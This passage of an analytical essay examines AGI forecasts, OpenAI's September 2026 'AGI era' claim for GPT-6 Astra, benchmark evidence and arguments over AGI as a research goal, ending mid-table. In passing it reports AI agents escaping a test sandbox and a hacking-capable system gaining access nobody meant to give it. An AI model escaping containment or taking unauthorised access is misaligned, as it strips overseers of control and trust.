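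The experts also gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. By November, METR's horizon at 50 per cent reliability had grown to about a working week. For GPT-5, that horizon was about 5.5 times as long as the one at 80 per cent. If the same ratio holds for the newest models, they can already do tasks of about seven hours with 80 per cent reliability, so the experts' date may be more than three years too late. Nobody can yet check the same experts' date of 2050 for AGI in a comparable way.

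Others have begun to score forecasts in this way, with mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly accurate. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of progress up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Both results may be right, since they cover different periods and questions.

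But good forecasts of narrow milestones may be of little help in predicting AGI. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later, and the two groups did about equally well. They disagreed mainly about how soon rising benchmark scores would lead to automated research and economic change. Some expect this to happen quickly, while others think scores could keep rising for decades first, so a question about benchmarks alone can't distinguish between them.

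A narrow milestone can also be hard to check. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition captures an important aspect of dependence on AI, but no company is likely to face that choice, so checking the milestone would require asking the company's managers what they would do and relying on their answer.

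Splitting a broad question into its parts would still remove much of the confusion. If Metaculus asked separately about the conversation, the car, the question set and the coding problems, readers could see that AI had probably already passed two of the tests, and which of the other two was pushing the forecast date later. Another question about whole occupations, settled by a panel, could cover what the four tests miss.

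## The claim of September 2026 that the AGI era had begun

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out the following week. Forecasters, by contrast, write down what would settle a question before they know the answer.

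### What OpenAI's leaders said before the launch

Earlier in the year, Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, and conceded that AGI would still take many "medium-sized breakthroughs". Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models could go was settled, and that they would lead to AGI.

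Altman's later remarks are hard to reconcile. Before Astra came out, he described AGI as very close and the previous model, GPT-5.6, as near the threshold (龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). In July he said that the singularity had arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The article uses "singularity" for the point at which AI surpasses humans, a higher bar than matching them. Yet in August he still expected AGI, the lower milestone, only by the end of the year.

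The August forecast comes from interviews for Heath's TIME article *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), published on 26 August. Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that the company would call AGI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). OpenAI would apply the label itself, and nobody outside the company could examine the system if it stayed internal. Altman also expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing". Invention is a different standard from the one in OpenAI's charter, which concerns economically valuable work. Much of that work, such as processing invoices, requires no invention.

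Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, estimated that month that the company was "80% of the way" to AGI, according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026). About a week later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. They may have been using different definitions of AGI, or Brockman may have thought the era could begin before AGI was complete.

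Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that by the day of the launch, Altman had also told the *Sources* podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". This doesn't contradict what he told TIME, since someone can dislike a label and still predict that his company will use it. But if the term is only marketing, his forecast of when that will happen is about what OpenAI will announce rather than what its system will be able to do.

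In *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), the Chinese outlet 新智元 suspected a commercial motive for the date. It argued that Altman had to make his AGI claim before OpenAI sold shares to the public in 2027, because Anthropic might by then be listed, profitable and worth twice as much. This is speculation about his reasons, though a company preparing to sell shares does gain from seeming close to its stated goal.

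### What Brockman claimed on 3 September

At the briefing, Brockman imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created. He thought the answer would be "about this time", and added, "I think it might be about this model." *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he thought it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and that anyone who wished to call Astra the first AGI could reasonably do so. He also said that AGI had come in pieces, not in one big moment as he had once expected.

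Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to a report from the briefing that Siegler quotes, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman had also used the word "spiritual" when he retreated from his remark to Forbes.

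| Claim | Did Brockman make it? |
|---|---|
| He personally thinks OpenAI has reached AGI | Yes |
| People will later date AGI to about this time | Yes, as a prediction |
| Astra is the model they will pick | Only as a possibility |
| Astra is AGI | No, he left that to users |
| OpenAI formally declares that it has achieved AGI | No |
| Astra has passed a stated test of AGI | No |

Brockman gave a longer and more tentative account in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement and published the day after. He said "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now", and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A poll could test this prediction about opinion by asking people whether a given model is AGI, but a majority might say yes while meaning very different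 things by the term.

Earlier in the interview, Brockman praised Turing for replacing an undefined question about intelligence with an operational definition, but he did not offer one for AGI. The closest he came was describing a system that can learn, including from its user, and adapt to the user's needs. He considered it a detail whether such a system stores memories in its weights or in written notes. A model that keeps its memories in excellent notes might therefore fit Brockman's description and still score zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

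The AGI Society quotes a stronger line from this interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but the line does not appear in the published transcript. It matches the personal view that Fried reported from the briefing, so the society may have quoted it accurately but attributed it to the wrong event.

### Why Brockman singled out computer use

Brockman spoke of an AGI era mainly because Astra could operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Previously, developers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to use, and many programs did not allow one. Software already has an interface for human users, who have a very general kind of intelligence. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports Brockman's argument that an AI able to use that interface can use a program without a connector.

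This is a good argument that computer use widens the range of tasks an AI can attempt, but a weaker one that the AI can do them well. Someone who can open every menu in an accounting program may still know nothing about accounting. The argument also doesn't cover work done away from a screen.

Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol more in speed than in success rate, according to OpenAI's own figures. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary desktop software, Astra completed 72.6 per cent of tasks and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent and about 75 minutes for Sol. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, Astra needed 55 minutes of running time for each completed task (40 / 0.726), compared with 114 for Sol, which would halve a customer's waiting time. Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks, and the figures don't include human success rates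 or times for comparison.

### Huang's three announcements

Huang had already declared that AGI had arrived in March of that year. He cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

On 26 August he told investors on an earnings call that AGI had been reached for many tasks. 新智元 reported that he also dismissed the question, saying the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is, let alone how to measure AGI. Eleven days later he wrote without qualification that AGI had arrived.

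The phrase "AGI for many tasks" is strange because the G stands for "general". Outperforming people at one task, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic, does not make a system AGI. If Huang meant that AI now matches people at many separate tasks, few would disagree, but that had been true for years and was no reason to date the start of AGI to September.

In his September post Huang also noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more would soon come online. TechSpot thought he sounded in both March and September as if he was trying to sell chips. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim and offered no evidence for it beyond the release of Astra, so it needs support from someone else, though his interest doesn't make it false.

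### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, which Brockman and Huang had not done. The tests range from Turing's imitation game to DeepMind's levels of AGI, and include some that need a body, such as the coffee test, as well as established measures of robots, self-driving cars and automated scientific discovery.

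Only some of the evidence came from tests of Astra itself. ARC Prize had tested the model on its unfamiliar games, where it scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depending on the harness. The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain. Those results make it likely that Astra would do well, but a newer model isn't necessarily better at everything. For instance, a company might train it to admit that it is an AI, which would make it very likely to fail the imitation game. For some other proposed parts of general intelligence, nobody had evaluated Astra directly.

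OpenAI had reported results on many newer benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using desktop software | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks for AI agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work done through typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions from many fields | 57.2% |
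| AutomationBench | Automating tasks | 41.4% |

The percentages are not on a common scale, so the 56-point gap between the highest and lowest scores does not by itself show a jagged profile. Astra's score on AutomationBench would be above human level if skilled people averaged 35 per cent, and far below it if they averaged 90. Specialists in many fields wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and very few people could answer more than half of them, so Astra's 57.2 per cent there may be more impressive than its 72.6 per cent at operating a desktop computer.

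To judge the claim from this list, a reader would still have to choose which tests count, set a human baseline and decide how to treat poor results. The AGI Society gathered the evidence without claiming to have settled these questions. Its comparison is still more useful than the announcements, because a reader with a definition in mind can look for the results relevant to it.

TechSpot noted that Astra also trailed Anthropic's Claude on some benchmarks. Anyone who based a claim of AGI on test scores would therefore have to explain why Astra qualified as AGI and a close rival did not.

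### A proof by a different model

Within days of the announcements, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof. Astra then put it into a form that a computer can check, and verified it.

The AGI Society warned against counting the discovery as evidence about Astra. The stronger model that solved the problem may have relied on abilities that Astra lacks, and the harder the problem, the more likely it is that the difference between the two models mattered. Astra translated the argument into formal steps, which is difficult but doesn't require finding the argument, so its work is evidence of a narrower skill.

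Brockman personally believed that *OpenAI* had reached AGI, and Altman's August forecast was about an internal system. The proof came from an unreleased model, so it supports both claims more than anything Astra did. The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so the two models might count together. But people outside OpenAI could not test the internal model on a spreadsheet, a lease or an unfamiliar game, and a single mathematical result, however great, doesn't show that a system is general.

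### Supporters, sceptics and people who thought it old news

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the language models of the time were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He restated the argument to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A language model learns only to predict the next word, but doing that well requires knowing grammar and a great deal about the world. Once it can handle language, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. He treats how well it does them as a separate question, so in his view the first large language models were already general, although they were barely articulate.

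One objection from neuroscience is that people who lose their language after brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language is not the foundation of all other human abilities. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. His position is consistent, but it sets a low standard for AGI. A system could be general in this sense and bad at almost every job, which is not what an investor or a worried employee takes "AGI" to mean.

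Two researchers from the small community that first used the term disagreed with him. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness said that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Like Chollet, he judges a system's intelligence partly by how much it needs to reach its abilities. Ben Goertzel, whose book popularized the name, had been using Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself. He thought it lacked a creative spark. But a machine that can do whatever Goertzel asks, as well as he could and more quickly, would be human-level by many definitions. His complaint suggests that he now expects something more from AGI, or that he judges it by tasks he wouldn't think to delegate.

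Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He judges a system by its weakest ability, so one such failure is enough for him to rule out AGI. DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, published in November, found easy questions that leading models did not answer reliably. That supports his suspicion about current models in general, though many people also fail at things that an eight-year-old can do, such as solving a Rubik's cube.

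Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked why economic value should decide what counts as general intelligence, when the charter's wording favours productivity over care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. She did not believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Her reason better supports the conclusion that nobody can tell, since without a stable definition the claim can be neither confirmed nor refuted.

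Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, objected to announcing AGI alongside a product. He thought this made it sound as if the world would change overnight, when nothing would, and that it could feed a growing public backlash against AI. He also thought that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was treating it as one. Altman had just said much the same.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

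Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, responded to Huang by pointing to a test, the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. They had agreed that an AI doing at least eight of them would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Seven of the tasks are things that a capable professional or a keen amateur might do:

- follow a new film and answer questions about its characters and plot;
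- do the same for a new novel;
- write short biographies without making anything up;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The other three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement.

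The pass mark is eight, so a system that does all seven of the easier tasks still has to do one at prize-winning level. Hardly any individual could pass. A novelist with a Pulitzer probably can't formalize proofs, and a Nobel laureate may never have written a legal brief. Passing therefore requires far more than an ordinary person's ability, though it doesn't require matching the best human at every task. A system that fell just short could still be human-level in most of the senses that companies use.

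Astra learned ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than people did, and it formalized the Navier–Stokes proof. Both results are relevant, but the video-game task covers commercial games as well as small grid puzzles, and formalizing one proof doesn't show that a model can handle any proof it is given. The other model made the discovery itself, which might have impressed the judges.

Marcus and Brundage expected different results from their test and agreed on its terms well before anyone knew how Astra would perform, an advantage that the September announcements lacked. The judges will still need to use discretion, particularly about what is worthy of an Oscar.

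### What outsiders heard

Headlines did not always keep the hedges in Brockman's remarks. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) attributed to him the words that Huang would use three days later, and the article's summary said that Brockman considered Astra to be AGI. Franzen wrote that, according to OpenAI, the model likely marked the onset of AGI, and explained the term using the charter's definition. Readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI thought Astra outperformed people at most economically valuable work, which Brockman had not said.

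News reports of the same launch also explained AGI differently. The last column of the table shows how each explanation applies to a hypothetical system that works without help, does 60 per cent of paid work better than people, and does the rest worse.

| Report | How it explained AGI | Is the invented system AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Franzen | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Yes |
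| Forlini | Does all economically valuable work at least as well as humans | No |
| Information Age | Is as intelligent as humans | Unclear |
| TechSpot, first explanation | Does virtually anything at least as well as a human | No |
| TechSpot, second explanation | Does a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a human | Probably |

Forlini presented her version as a definition that OpenAI had once used, but the charter requires "most" work, not "all". The change makes AGI sound much further away, because a single job that machines do badly would rule it out. TechSpot used both of its explanations in one short article.

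Members of the public may understand the term differently. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. Someone who thinks AGI means a conscious machine would take "Welcome to the AGI era" to mean something very different from Brockman's claim about filling in forms and spreadsheets.

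Anthropic avoided this problem in surveys it published in October 2026 by asking about a particular achievement. Among staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly on how fast it would improve. Staff see unreleased models and research results, which may make them better informed. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and those who chose to respond may be more optimistic than their colleagues.

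The 39 per cent is not the share of Americans who expect AGI by 2030, because someone might expect AI to make a great discovery in chemistry but still be unable to run a household, or to do most office jobs without discovering anything.

### How companies have used the word since

Other developers did not adopt OpenAI's date for the start of the AGI era. A month later, in October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still put AGI two to three years away. He defines AGI differently from Brockman, so the two could agree on everything Astra can do and still give different dates. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, a claim that does not depend on any view of AGI.

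OpenAI's leaders have put more emphasis on what comes after AGI. Three days after the launch, the company announced its automated research intern, and on 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people. According to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Altman said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". In July he had said that the singularity was already here.

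Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed threshold or date either. Altman was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if AI companies allowed full recursive self-improvement, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. Governments can't enforce a limit on a "spiritual concept", so they would need a measurable threshold, and OpenAI did not supply one for AGI. Altman gave TIME a deadline of the end of December for an internal system that OpenAI would call AGI.

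## Whether AGI should remain a goal

If AGI is as poorly defined as Altman says, researchers might do better to aim at something else. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argued for this in 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced an AGI era. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors, from universities, non-profits and companies including Google and Hugging Face, wrote it for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "north-star goal" to mean a single distant aim that guides a whole field. They deliberately don't define AGI, because one of their main complaints is that people who use the term want different things.

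### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same term and assume they share a goal | News reports and marketing repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts produce claims that no experiment could refute | Researchers described a model that linked objects to their visual context as showing "imagination" |
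| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about what matters as purely technical | Measures of "universal intelligence" |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck decides the goal | OpenAI's charter judges AI by economic value |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for | Nobody can test a system under normal operating conditions if it is meant for any environment |
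| Normalized exclusion | People affected by the technology have no say in its goals | OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a profit threshold for AGI |

The best-known measure of universal intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, shows how a formula can contain a value judgement. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describe it as an agent's average performance across all tasks that a computer could represent, with more weight on simpler tasks. In symbols,

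score = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

where the sum runs over all the tasks, *V* is the agent's performance on a task, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A task with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Calming a frightened patient takes far more bits to describe than a simple number game, so it hardly affects the score. A mathematician may have good reasons for this weighting, but a hospital would not choose it.

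The earlier cases are good evidence of the first trap. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract about AGI and had to add a second test four years later, and news reports of the same product launch explained AGI in incompatible ways.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have weaker evidence for some of their other criticisms of AGI as a goal. They argue that it aggravates researchers' habits of chasing records on popular benchmarks and leaving out the people their work affects. But they acknowledge that these habits exist in many parts of AI, and they don't compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. For example, they doubt that the ARC puzzles do more good than harm, because the puzzles attract record-chasing and press attention. But a company could chase the same records without mentioning AGI.

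### What would replace the goal

The paper's first recommendation is to set specific goals. For example, a hospital and a developer might agree to halve the time radiologists spend on a chest scan without missing more tumours. They could then check whether they had succeeded, and a radiologist could object that reducing false alarms matters more than saving time.

The second recommendation is to pursue many goals by many methods, and to divide computing power more evenly among them. As a warning, the paper cites the decades in which AI researchers neglected deep learning, the basis of today's models, while companies invested heavily in expert systems. The third is to include users, data workers, affected communities and other disciplines in choosing the goals.

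If the field still wants one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is even harder to test than AGI, and nearly every AI company already claims to do it. They point out that established methods can check whether a technology meets people's needs, but these apply to a particular technology and a particular group. The field would therefore still rely mostly on the specific goals.

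Companies already use more specific targets, such as building an automated research intern or completing a share of freelance projects. But these mostly measure how much human work AI can take over, so they satisfy the first recommendation better than the second. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) describe AGI as the completion of a programme to automate human labour, and propose research on AI that works with people instead.

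One of Unger and Narayanan's proposals is a "white box" agent that shows its sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that a person can step in partway. They argue that if coding agents had learned to produce only finished programs, which people can run but can hardly read or edit, software engineers could accept or reject the result but not improve it, and the agents would probably replace engineers instead of helping them. They think AI in many other professions is in roughly this position, because there are few public records of how a lawyer or a doctor gets from a first draft to a final one.

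### Why reaching AGI might change little at first

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from May 2025 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it changed the war within weeks. They expect AGI to have neither property, so a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act. Their argument has four main premises:

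1. AI affects the economy only as people adopt it. Adoption requires products, trained staff, reorganized firms and new laws, and for electricity and computing it took decades.
2. Capability is different from power. A system may be able to manage a pension fund, but it has no power over one until somebody gives it access.
3. No laboratory test can establish that AI outperforms people at most valuable work, because that depends on how society uses it. For example, AI cannot replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run trials on patients.
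4. AGI does not imply recursive self-improvement, and either could arrive without the other.

Together, the first two premises mean that a jump in AI's ability need not cause a jump in its effects, which depend as much on the speed of adoption as on the model. Suppose a new model raises the share of office work that AI can do from 40 to 60 per cent overnight. If one employer in 20 hands over the newly feasible work each year, the share that AI actually does rises by one percentage point in the first year. If all employers do so within a year, it rises by 20 points.

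The third premise is too strong. DeepMind's 2023 levels rate a system by what it could do, even if laws or customs prevent its use. It makes sense to want to know this, and it can be partly measured. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are more informative than an exam, though less informative than watching AI do a whole job for a year.

### The argument tested against 2026

AI capabilities improved quickly after the essay appeared, as rising Remote Labor Index scores show, and AI became much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years. They think this could lead to "cognitive industrialization", in which the mental work that today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity, even if the best models stop improving.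 Low prices remove one obstacle to adoption, but firms would still have to reorganize their work.

Software development is the best test so far, because programmers adopted AI early. In a note on Anthropic's estimates of how much research its models lead, Narayanan writes that many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they still need human engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

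This supports the view that outcomes lag behind capabilities, but it weakens the claim that adoption takes decades. Within about a year, many software companies changed how they write code. Other industries will probably be slower, since programmers already work on computers and can check a program by running it. Still, if firms adopted AI in a year or two and benefited from it within five, the economy would change much faster than it did with electricity.

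Recursive self-improvement is a bigger challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, because it requires adoption only inside an AI company. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that delegating research to AI can speed up progress, at least on well-specified tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for this possibility and called for early warning systems. Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps from recursive self-improvement. This condition is reasonable, but it means the framework can't predict whether a discontinuity is coming.

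Tests of open-ended work give some reason to doubt that AGI is close. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that leading AI agents produced. METR's staff were similarly unimpressed when they asked models to design new tests. These results concern 2026 models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve.

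This year's events also blurred the distinction between capability and power. The compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure showed that a system that is good at hacking can gain access nobody meant to give it, so its power depends partly on its capability. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in August also show that a capability threshold can be a reason to act. This doesn't refute the argument that AGI is not a useful threshold, because the restrictions depended on the model's hacking ability, not on whether it was AGI.

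Genewein and colleagues also doubt that AGI will bring a single great change, but for nearly the opposite reason. They think AI may keep accelerating past the human level and put society through a series of transformations. Under either argument, governments have little reason to wait for AGI before preparing, but they would prepare for a slow transition under the first and repeated shocks under the second.

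### The argument that AGI is already here

If AGI arrived years ago and few people noticed, that would also be evidence that it was not much of a milestone. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, made the case in October 2023 by describing five ways in which the language models of the time were general:

- They could discuss almost any topic that people had written about online.
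- They could do many kinds of task, such as summarizing, translating and answering customers.
- Some could handle images or sound as well as text.
- They could use dozens of languages.
- They could follow instructions for a new task from a description or a few examples.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put most weight on the last, because it lets a model attempt tasks that its designers never imagined. They compare these models to ENIAC, which was built in 1945. It was slow and unreliable, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for many jobs.

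The comparison between computers and language models works for generality but not for usefulness. A slow computer with the right program eventually produces the right payroll, but a weak language model may quickly produce a wrong one. This is why DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", published a month after the essay, rated two of the essay's examples, ChatGPT and Bard, as only "Emerging AGI".

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), his reply to the essay, Marcus recalled that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Past overoptimism of this kind is a good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the essay's claim.

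The February 2026 comment in *Nature* made a similar argument about much stronger models. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that its four authors, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, judge AI by increasingly demanding evidence, as people judge one another:

| Level of evidence | What it includes | Did leading models meet it, according to the comment? |
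|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, and doctoral-level problems in several fields | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required |

Chen and his colleagues don't require the third level because hardly any human reaches it. They also don't require a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They think company leaders often ask for perfect reliability or great discoveries because these would be profitable, and so demand more of a machine than of a person.

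Their standard seems fair for intelligence, but it is a poor guide to employability. An olympiad medallist who forgot every conversation overnight would still be intelligent but hard to employ. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because many readers now associate "AGI" with machines that can do most people's jobs.

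### Replies about learning, creativity and mechanism

According to Musser, Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn more from less, and he also objects to using vast amounts of computing for even the simplest query. Today's models do read far more than any person does, but Bach is judging how a system learns, while Agüera y Arcas is judging what it can do once it has learned. Two systems can perform a task equally well even if one took far longer to learn it, but the faster learner is more useful when the tasks keep changing.

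Genewein and colleagues' theoretical ideal of intelligence is a method of learning, so they think the fair comparison is with a language model's design and training process, not with the finished model.

Goertzel's objection that Astra lacks a creative spark is harder to assess. If he means that Astra cannot produce ideas that experts find both new and useful, researchers could test this by having experts rate its ideas alongside human ones without knowing the source. If he means that Astra produces ideas in the wrong way, no such test would change his mind. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call the second kind of objection "prescriptive", because it specifies how someone must build a system as well as what the system must do. They reject such objections and say that if a test seems insufficient, critics should improve it.

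In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that there is no need to assume language models are intelligent. Engineers built them and know their basic operation, the statistical prediction of text, which he says explains what they do. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

Any machine would seem to fail this condition, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism. Neuroscientists may also explain the human brain completely one day, but few people would then conclude that humans had never been intelligent. Vannacci would probably answer that the concept of intelligence comes from humans. His claim that engineers already have a sufficient explanation is also open to dispute. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says that researchers do not understand why their systems succeed.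 Knowing that a model predicts the next word doesn't explain how it proves a theorem.

### The case for keeping the goal

A shared goal can hold a research community together for decades. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, when interest and funding were low, people who talked about building thinking machines risked being thought mad. The few who persisted united around AGI. _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025) still treats AGI as a rigorous field of research, distinct from the hype, and uses as its model an artificial scientist that can plan and carry out useful experiments.

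This history also supports the variety of goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want. AGI research survived because some people pursued it when it was unfashionable, and it now attracts so much money that other aims may need people willing to do the same for them. Their paper opposes AGI as the field's guiding goal, which leaves room for it as one goal among several.

AGI might also mark the point at which stricter safety duties begin. OpenAI uses the term this way in its charter, where it promises to help a rival that comes close to building AGI first. A broad term has an advantage over a list of specific abilities, because a law that lists only hacking, biological weapons and automated research doesn't cover a system with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to include.

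But a duty that begins at AGI may begin too late, since a system could help make a pandemic virus while being bad at most other things. It may also never begin if the company bound by it decides what counts as AGI. In 2026 developers acted on narrower thresholds, such as critical hacking ability. Narayanan considers AI that improves itself without people a more important and practical target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing used in training. A law could cover both kinds of danger without using the term AGI by listing specific abilities and requiring a general review of any model much stronger than its predecessors.

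Defenders of the goal can reply that AGI can be defined more precisely, as *A Definition of AGI* attempts to do. Genewein and colleagues define it less exactly, as the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They note that people become more capable as their tools improve, so they use today's humans as the benchmark. They set a much higher bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Nobody could run that test, but it is clear enough for discussing how AI might get from AGI to superintelligence.

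A precise definition helps only if people use it. *A Definition of AGI* had been public for almost a year when OpenAI announced an AGI era in September 2026, but the company's president did not cite it or any other definition. This supports the fear of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that the words "intelligence" and "general" will keep suggesting enormous benefits however carefully researchers define them.

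*Pathways to AGI* offers a sensible compromise, which is to treat AGI as a contested area of research rather than a milestone that a company can declare it has reached first. Researchers could keep studying general intelligence, but contracts, laws and product announcements would have to specify something that other people can check.

### Words, facts and aims

Asking people to continue a debate without the term AGI can show what they disagree about. When Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, Aguilera Briones notes, people largely agreed about what the model did but argued over whether it counted as AGI. Most of that argument would have disappeared without the term.

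He compares "intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, terms from areas such as art and politics that both describe and praise. More evidence doesn't settle who deserves such a term, because people who agree on the description may still disagree about the praise.

| Dispute | Mainly about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
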